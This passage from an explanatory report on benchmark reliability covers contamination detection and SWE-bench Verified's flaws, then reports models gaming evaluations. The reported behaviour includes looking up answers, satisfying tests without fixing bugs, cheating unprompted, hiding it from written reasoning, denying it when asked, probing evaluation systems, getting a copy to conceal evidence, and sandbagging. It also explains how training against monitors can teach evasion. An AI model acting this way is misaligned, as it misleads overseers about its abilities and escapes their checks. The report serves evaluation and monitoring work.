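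This method has a mathematical limit on false alarms, which few other detectors have. The limit holds only if the published order of the questions is arbitrary, which it isn't if, for example, the questions are numbered. Test makers can ensure that the limit holds by shuffling the questions before they publish them. The method needs the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. It also cannot detect paraphrases, or questions that entered the training data one at a time.

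### Before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training data ended. An evaluator can compare the model's scores on questions from before and after that date. Suppose a model with data up to the end of 2025 scores 70% on programming problems from 2025 and 55% on problems from 2026. The newer problems may simply be harder. If an older model that could not have seen either set scores 50% and 40%, difficulty could account for 10 of the 15 points.

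Finding a suitable older model is often the hard part. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare models from before and after each test's release. For 9 of the 11 tests, no model in a set of 12 was old enough to be clean. A set of 69 models included some clean ones, but they were so much weaker than the newer models that the estimated effect of contamination on scores for the arithmetic test GSM8K was positive under one averaging method and negative under another.

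A recent question may also follow an old template, so its date doesn't guarantee that it is new in substance. Each batch of questions works only until developers train models on it, so test makers have to keep writing more.

### A newly written twin

Instead of waiting for new questions, evaluators can write a second test that resembles the public one as closely as possible. Suppose a model scores 80% on a public test with 1,319 questions and 74% on a twin with 1,205. The gap is 6 percentage points, and its standard error is

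√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,319 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,205) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. The gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to come from the chance selection of questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 points.

But the twin may be harder than the public test. Suppose another model finished training before the public test existed, and it scores 78% on the public test and 75% on the twin. Its 3-point gap cannot come from contamination. Subtracting that from the first model's 6-point gap leaves 3 points, and if the two models' errors are independent, the standard error rises to √(1.7² + 1.7²), or about 2.4 points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the first model's gap is no longer clear evidence of contamination.

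The sizes in this example are those of GSM8K's test set and GSM1k, a set written to resemble it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k without help from any language model. They matched it to GSM8K on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

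In another check, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes each. That suggests GSM1k is no harder, but with only 14 participants, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.4, so the check could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both tests, but they were much weaker than the models under suspicion.

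Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed almost no gap. One of the models with the largest gaps did not seem especially likely to have been trained on the text of GSM8K. Another family's training data included a few GSM8K problems, but this gave it no visible advantage. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose among versions of a model.

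ConStat, the 2024 method that compares a test with a similar reference test, uses about 20 other models, instead of one or two, to correct for differences in difficulty. It counts any advantage that does not carry over to the reference test as contamination, however it arose. To validate the method, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated 61 models. ConStat detected 98% of them when the reference test used newly generated questions, and 89% of those trained on the original questions when it used paraphrases.

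Among public models, ConStat estimated that scores were inflated by about 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, 7 for Llama 3 70B on the science test ARC, and 6 for Yi-34B on two tests. The true inflation could be larger, since the reference models may be contaminated too.

### What paraphrases miss

Paraphrasing an old question takes much less work than writing a new one. It also keeps the numbers and the answer the same, which should help match the difficulty, but the difficulty can still change. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so without a correction every model would have looked contaminated.

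Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured this effect by also paraphrasing questions that were never published, so any gap between the two versions must come from the rewriting. To test how much contamination a comparison with paraphrases can reveal, they then trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions in their original wording and compared the change in accuracy on those questions with the change on 100 others. The table gives averages over four training runs, in percentage points.

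| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Difference that an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, about three quarters of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, so the comparison missed that share. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. The experiment also used small models and a concentrated leak, so the proportion may differ in a large model that saw each question only a few times.

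On ARC, Opoku and Banahene rewrote the questions but kept the multiple-choice options. A model that had memorised the right options gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewritten ones, so an auditor comparing the two would have found no contamination. Rewriting the options as well reduced the gain to 24 points.

A small audit can also miss contamination. Opoku and Banahene audited five public models with 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC and found no clear sign of contamination. But when they simulated audits of that size, their rule for declaring contamination detected a 10-point advantage from the exact wording in only 5% of the simulations on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. Their result therefore rules out only a very large advantage.

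Newly written questions can reveal some contamination that paraphrases miss. Xiao and Cheng analysed models that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on paraphrased test questions. The models did slightly worse on the original questions than on the paraphrases, so comparing the two did not reveal the contamination. But they scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on new questions.

The same problem affects Xiao and Cheng's main result. They ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions and again by their scores on paraphrases, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997. They conclude that contamination raises scores but does little to change the order of the models. But if most of the advantage carries over to paraphrases, the second ranking is contaminated too. Their comparison with newly generated questions is better evidence, and it also showed a high correlation,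 0.972. Individual scores can still be unreliable when the overall ranking is stable. The largest excess they found was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

### What reinforcement learning hides

Many other detectors look for unusual confidence, because models tend to give a higher probability to text they have trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors on models trained on half of the questions from six tests. It measured each detector by its AUC, here the probability that the detector ranks a question the model has seen as more suspicious than one the model has not seen.

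Some detectors worked at first. The best had an AUC of 0.89, and a simple one based on the model's average confidence had 0.75. The researchers then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it answered other questions and a program rewarded the correct answers. The AUCs fell to 0.80 and 0.61. After 156 training steps, far fewer than developers use for some advanced models, several of the simple detectors were little better than guessing.

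The inflated scores mostly remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the six tests, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same kinds of training without the test questions. The contaminated model still had the answers memorized, but it had become more confident on questions it had not seen, which closed the gap in confidence that the detectors look for. Wang and colleagues traced this change to clipping, a common technique that limits the influence of unusual answers on each update. Without clipping, the AUC of the simple detector fell by 2 points instead of 14.

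Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. When the researchers trained finished reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions, one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but almost every detector performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, so their confidence differed little between those and the questions they had trained on.

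*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to detect test questions that a model saw during reinforcement learning. The auditor asks for an answer, then for a different solution, and compares how uncertain the model was at each word of the two responses. A model that earned rewards for one solution tends to repeat it. But a model that never saw the question might also repeat its solution if the problem has only one natural solution.

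### How OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well models fix real bugs in 12 public Python projects, using hidden tests to check each fix. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable benchmark, and AI developers soon routinely reported their scores on it when announcing models.

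By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned, and the other 7 had various faults. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved almost 97% of the remaining problems.

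Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One, from the Django project, required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in all 500 problems. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. One judge model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's staff read the strongest cases.

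All three models had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 was shown only a problem number and part of a sentence, and it reproduced the exact condition that one fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a description and its fix from the problem number alone. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. The examples prove that the models had seen some answers, but not that most of their success came from memory.

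The two kinds of fault also interact. One hidden test passes only if the model creates a function called get_annotation, a name that the description does not mention. A model that solves the problem without having seen the original fix will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the fix can pass. The faulty tests therefore favor contaminated models over clean ones, and removing either fault alone would not make the scores reliable.

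On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same search for contamination found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation because of faulty tests, which that search could not reveal.

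### Private tests and who can see them

Keeping a test private prevents its questions from entering training data through the public internet. It does not help if the model has learned from the material the questions were drawn from, or if developers have trained it on many questions of the same type. A private test can also leak when it is used, because evaluators must send the questions to a company to test a model that runs on its servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies typically do not train on such data, but they kept some GSM1k questions unused in case the others leaked.

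Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can look for wrong answers in GSM8K, but outsiders could not do the same for most of FrontierMath and had to rely on Epoch AI's own audit. Outsiders also cannot repeat the evaluation without the owner's help or judge whether the problems are a fair sample of the subject.

FrontierMath also shows that a private test may not be private from everyone. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, for the hardest problems in the original version, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself.

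The held-out problems can be used to check for memorised answers. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen (25%) and 3 of the 28 it had (11%), the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. With so few problems, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage from having seen the problems. The comparison also assumes that the two parts are equally hard.

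A developer with access to the problems can benefit even without training a model on them. It could use them to choose between versions of a model, or collect training material on the same kinds of mathematics. Either might raise the scores on both parts, and then comparing the two scores would not reveal the advantage. These results contain no evidence that OpenAI did this, but other developers did not have the same opportunity, which makes their scores harder to compare with OpenAI's.

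Test makers can restore some of the outside scrutiny lost by keeping questions private. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems as examples, but readers can infer little from them about the error rate in the other 326. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, so that outsiders could check the questions behind the old scores. A test maker could also give independent reviewers confidential access before the first scores appear, and publish a list of everyone who has seen the questions.

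## Models that get the score without doing the task

A model that never saw a test's answers in training may still find them during the test. Many tests let the model run programs, and some give it internet access, which it can use to look for a published solution. A model can also produce output that the grader accepts even though the model has not done the task. Both are forms of gaming, which means getting a score in a way the task was not meant to allow.

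*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes solution contamination and grader gaming, two ways a model can get the score without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote it, work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Solution contamination differs from contamination of training data, because a model can look up the answer to a question written after its training ended.

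### Gaming in CAISI's logs

CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for passes that models had obtained in these ways. The percentages are minimums.

| Test | How the model passed | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer to a hacking puzzle online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Found a later version of the software, which included the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the hidden tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
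| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Disabled a server without using the specified weakness | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. CAISI found that GPT-5 had passed by using a published solution three times and o3 once, while none of the other models had.

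CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified. One of the models, o4-mini, passed five problems without a proper fix. Those five passes are 0.2% of all the runs but 1% of o4-mini's, so an average over several models can hide a larger error in one model's score.

On CVE-Bench, several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. Across CAISI's tests, attempts to game the task failed much more often than they succeeded. For example, models often tried to guess a Cybench flag but never guessed correctly.

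These low rates do not mean that gaming is always rare. CAISI's *Background* mentions that the company Scale AI caught models looking up test answers online. Blocking a website that hosts many of the tests lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Gaming also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that uses the intended method can score lower than an equally capable one that doesn't.

### IQuest-Coder's corrected score

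The open coding model IQuest-Coder-V1's first published score on SWE-bench Verified was 81.4%. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that the model had copied the answer from the project's later history in 24.4% of the runs. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, its developers had used an outdated test environment that left this history accessible. They reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

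The correction was much smaller than the share of runs with copying. If the developers ran each of the 500 problems once, the model copied on 122 of them, but its score fell by only 26 problems in the clean rerun. The model could probably have solved many of those 122 without copying. Counting them all as failures could have lowered the score to 57%, far below the rerun's result.

Epoch AI prevents this kind of copying by blocking network access and deleting each project's later history. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline too. For its hacking tests, it lets models install software and visit a list of approved websites, because people doing the same work would consult documentation. Blocking all internet access could make these tests less realistic and cause them to understate what a model can do.

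### Reviewing transcripts

A pass obtained by gaming gets the same score as a real one, so evaluators have to read the transcripts to tell them apart, which can take a long time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts from a set of hacking tasks, and many of the transcripts were over 10,000 words long. At 10,000 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, or roughly two years of full-time work.

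Evaluators therefore use language models for most of the searching. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed advice on this, and CAISI has described its own process. The main steps are to define what counts as gaming, search the logs, check the results by hand, estimate how many cases the search missed, and recalculate the score.

The definition matters because a test's instructions may not match what its makers consider acceptable. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives two examples from CAISI's own tests. The Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up the answers. The CVE-Bench instructions forbade looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the software's source code. Clearer rules reduced false alarms in the search.

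In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI searches for cheating by giving three models the transcript, a list of prohibited actions with examples, the original score and the intended solution. Each model reports what it found, where, and how confident it is on a scale from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5. Without the intended solution, the reviewing models often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts.

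CAISI found it useful to begin with a search that flags too much, because a person can reject a false alarm but may never look at a transcript that the search missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the reviewing model cite the relevant lines, because it may report something that isn't in the transcript. The reviewing model may also start doing the task instead of reviewing the attempt. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns the transcript into an account of what the tested model did, with links to the original text.

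People then check a sample of the transcripts, ideally without knowing which ones the search flagged. The sample should include some that it did not flag. Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at passes that took surprisingly few steps, and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. CAISI's staff checked every successful case of gaming that CAISI reported.

To estimate how many cases a search for gaming misses, an evaluator can test it on transcripts known to contain gaming. Suppose the search finds 40 of 50 known cases, or 80%. It then flags 60 of 1,000 new transcripts, and people confirm gaming in 45 of those. If the search finds the same share of cases in the new transcripts, the true number is about 45 / 0.8, or 56.

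That estimate may be too low, because the 50 known cases are ones that somebody has already noticed. Reading a random sample of the 940 unflagged transcripts avoids this problem, as it does for the unflagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If people read 100 of them carefully and find no gaming, up to about 28 of the 940 could still contain some, at the 95% confidence level, so the total could be between 45 and about 73.

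The 45 confirmed cases are a lower bound on how often the model gamed the test, because people have removed the false alarms but nobody has added the cases that the search missed. The count doesn't set a minimum for how much the model's score rose, since a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved anyway, as with IQuest-Coder.

The last step is to recalculate the score. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, passing 50 genuinely, passing 10 by gaming and failing 40.

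| Treatment of the 10 gamed passes | Score | What it assumes about the model without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | It would have passed all 10 |
| Discard them | 50 / 90 = 56% | It would have passed them at the same rate as the other 90 |
| Count them as failures | 50% | It would have passed none |

Closing the loophole and repeating the attempts is better because it measures what would otherwise be assumed. But this works only for loopholes the evaluator knows about, and the model may find another.

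Transcript review can also reveal faults that make a score too low. UK AISI found that one model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The model often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Someone who saw only the score could have mistaken these refusals for a lack of hacking skill.

### The UK institute's study of five models

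In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it analysed had tried to cheat. The models had to find flags in simulated computer systems. UK AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. It did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

UK AISI used a language model to search the transcripts and tested the search on cases people had identified by hand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates below. Each model had 475 runs, and the ranges in the last column allow for chance variation, assuming the runs were independent.

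| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5–14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5–11.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Most of the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its search may have missed some cases. The rates also include failed attempts, so a rate of 14.1% does not mean a model's score was 14.1 points too high.

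More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, and UK AISI concludes that how developers train their models has a substantial effect. But in earlier research cited by CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two results may be compatible, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task. Such tasks also give evaluators a known correct result to check against, since an honest model should score zero.

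UK AISI once made a task impossible by misconfiguring a test. The model ran code on an outside internet service and tried to use it to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but UK AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

UK AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not reliably admit it, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which the institute thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

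A search for cheating needs to cover a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cases, because it decides at each step how much reasoning to write. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

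UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. This is reassuring about cheating that reviewers know how to recognise, but it cannot rule out other kinds.

### Three time horizons for one model

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

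METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. For this model, it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

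The results differ so much because the time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. Suppose that in ten attempts at the longest tasks, a model passes two legitimately, passes five by cheating, and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 40% (2/5) if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the time horizon extends beyond the longest tasks only if cheating counts as success.

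METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate when the model could have solved the task honestly, while undetected cheating raises it because it still counts as success. So 11.3 hours is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model can do.

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR had also already called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and 270 hours is far above that limit.

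The confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty about how to treat cheating. The interval for the usual method ends at 40 hours, so it excludes the 71-hour estimate from the same data. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could find a different rate.

METR then had to judge the model's abilities from other evidence, including test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks, and it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. If cheating had also inflated OpenAI's scores, the model would be less capable than they suggested and this conclusion would still hold, but scores that were too low would be a more serious problem.

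METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on that information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Faults that respond to the checks

Unlike a sensor, a model can change its behaviour in response to the checks on it, especially if developers use those checks in training.

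Suppose a test has ten loopholes, and a monitor can detect the use of nine of them. If a model uses all ten equally often, the monitor detects 90% of the gaming. The developer then penalizes the model during training each time the monitor raises an alarm. The model may learn to stop gaming the test, or it may learn to use only the tenth loophole. Alarms fall to zero in both cases, but in the second the scores are still inflated.

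METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR may become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their answers. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often recognise a test. METR monitors its evaluations for deliberate underperformance as well as cheating.

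### Better monitoring or better training

UK AISI describes training models not to cheat as a more fundamental solution than catching them. It would reduce the work of checking every result and help users who give a model tasks whose success is hard to verify. An Anthropic study published in August 2026 provides another reason to train models not to cheat. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the study found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

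Recent results suggest that frequent cheating is avoidable. The safety company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model. These rates are not comparable with UK AISI's because the tasks and definitions differ. A low rate could also mean that Gray Swan's checks missed some cheating.

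UK AISI warns that training may not easily solve the problem, since developers have known about it for more than a year. Outside evaluators can't control how a developer trains its models, so they need monitoring regardless. Monitoring also finds broken tasks and refusals, which would distort even an honest model's scores.

But monitoring may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's researchers reached a similar view about written reasoning in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finding that some advances let models do more without writing out their reasoning and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write.

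The two approaches can also conflict. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not penalising its model's written reasoning during training.

A developer could reduce this conflict by using one set of monitors in training and keeping another for evaluation only. Suppose the training monitors find cheating in 1% of runs after training. If the separate monitors also find about 1%, the improvement is probably real. If they find 10%, the model has probably learned to avoid the training monitors. Like using new questions to test for memorised answers, this check can fail if the two sets are too similar, because both sets of monitors may miss the same cheating.

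Saved transcripts provide another check, because a model cannot alter an old run to evade a monitor built later. The SWE-bench leaderboard includes transcripts with its scores. When users discovered that models could find answers in a project's later history, they were able to use those transcripts to assess how much this had affected the results.

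## Which fault is it, how sure are we, and what to do with the score

A failed check on a score usually leaves several explanations open, and engineers have the same problem with machines. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (Ng, Frisk and Krysander, 2020) simulated a turbocharged petrol engine with 11 possible faults and seven residuals, one for each sensor. An air leak behind the air filter and a faulty airflow sensor each set off only the airflow residual, so a mechanic could not have told from the residuals which part to repair.

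The researchers separated the two faults without adding a sensor, by combining the existing readings in new ways. This gave 441 candidate residuals, and a program selected 14. One compares the intake pressure with a prediction based partly on the measured airflow. It responded to the faulty sensor but not to the leak.

Engineers record such results in a fault signature matrix, a table showing which residuals respond to which faults. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) defines one fault as isolable from another if some residual responds to the first but not the second.

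### Signatures of evaluation faults

An evaluator can draw up the same kind of table. The one below uses six checks:

- A second harness runs the same tasks with the same answer key.
- A prediction from the model's other tests shows what its score should be.
- A reference run repeats the test with a fixed older model.
- Item results show which items everyone passes and which correlate badly with the total.
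- A newly written twin runs on the same harness, and other models' scores correct for its difficulty.
- A transcript review looks for shortcuts, crashes and refusals.

The table assumes that each fault is large enough to detect and affects only one test.

| Fault | Second harness | Other tests | Reference run | Item results | New twin | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
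| Wrong answer keys | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harness fault affecting one model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift in the tasks or grader | No | Yes | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Contamination | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gaming | Maybe | Yes | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Deliberate underperformance | No | Yes | No | No | No | Maybe |
| No fault: a real change in one skill | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

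Saturation and wrong answer keys produce the same pattern. The twin doesn't reveal wrong keys because they lower most models' scores, and the correction for difficulty removes that effect. To tell the two faults apart, an expert can solve the suspicious items without seeing the key. On a saturated test, the expert's answers will match the key.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, looks like a real weakness unless the model writes that it is doing it. Evaluators can also check for it by training the model briefly on similar tasks. If a few examples produce a skill that normally takes long training, the model probably had it already. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an EU code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, commits its signatories to minimising the risk of sandbagging and mentions this kind of training as one technique.

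The hardest pair to tell apart is a real improvement and contamination that also helps on the twin, because both raise the score on the old test and on the twin. A different benchmark for the same skill may separate them.

Two faults can also occur together. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) explains that engineers can sometimes recognise a pair of faults by combining their signatures, provided that the combination doesn't match any single fault. Here it can match one, because contamination sets off the twin and gaming sets off the transcript review, but gaming alone can set off both if the loophole exists only in the old test. Finding a shortcut in the transcripts therefore doesn't rule out contamination. To check for it, the evaluator has to close the loophole, rerun the test and see whether a gap remains.

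### A 12-point gain on one test

Suppose a developer's previous model scored 60% on a 500-item test and its new model scores 72%. The two models do equally well on every other test. The reference run is steady, and both models score 58% on a new 500-item twin of the test.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the 12-point gain and the zero gain on the twin. Each gain has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which puts it 2.8 standard errors from zero.

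In the table, the steady reference run counts against drift, and the flat twin counts against a real improvement. Contamination fits the pattern, and so does gaming that works only on the old test, for example by looking up published solutions. To see how strongly the evidence favours each, the evaluator needs a starting probability for every explanation and the chance that it would produce these results. All the figures here are invented:

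| Explanation | Probability before the checks | Chance of a steady reference run | Chance of no gain on the twin | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 50% | 95% | 5% | 9% |
| Contamination | 25% | 95% | 70% | 62% |
| Gaming | 15% | 95% | 50% | 27% |
| Drift | 10% | 10% | 50% | 2% |

For contamination, multiplying across the row gives 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.166. The four products add up to 0.266, so contamination's share is 0.166 / 0.266, or 62%.

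The next step is to read the transcripts. Suppose a review finds gaming in 80% of the cases where gaming caused the gain, and falsely reports it in 5% of the others. If the review finds nothing, the probability of contamination rises to 79%. If it reports gaming, the probability of gaming rises to 85%.

The starting probabilities affect the choice between contamination and gaming more than the conclusion that the score is inflated. If the evaluator starts with a 65% probability of a real improvement and 10% of contamination, the checks still lower the probability of a real improvement to 18%. But contamination and gaming are then almost equally likely, at 38% and 41%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the new score is inflated well before knowing which of the two is the cause.

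### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a check catches 90% of faulty results and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. Whether to believe an alarm depends on how common faults are:

| | One result in 10 is faulty | One result in 100 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results in 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |

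An alarm on a new, hastily built test therefore deserves more belief than the same alarm on one that several teams have audited.

Each added check raises the chance of a false alarm. If six independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability that at least one goes off on a sound result is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The evaluator could reduce that to 5% by lowering each check's false-alarm rate to about 0.85%, but each check would then miss more real faults.

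Another option is to act only when two checks go off, which cuts the false-alarm rate to about 3%. However, the signature table shows that only one check responds to saturation or wrong keys. If that check catches 90% of these faults, the rule would still miss about 79% of them, because it would usually also need a false alarm from one of the other five checks. Comparing the whole pattern of alarms with the signatures is better than counting alarms.

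### Checking in stages

Twin tests and careful transcript reviews take a lot of work, so evaluators can run quick checks on every score and use the slower methods only on scores that those checks flag. In this approach, called sequential checking, the evaluator updates the probability of a fault after each result and decides whether to stop checking.

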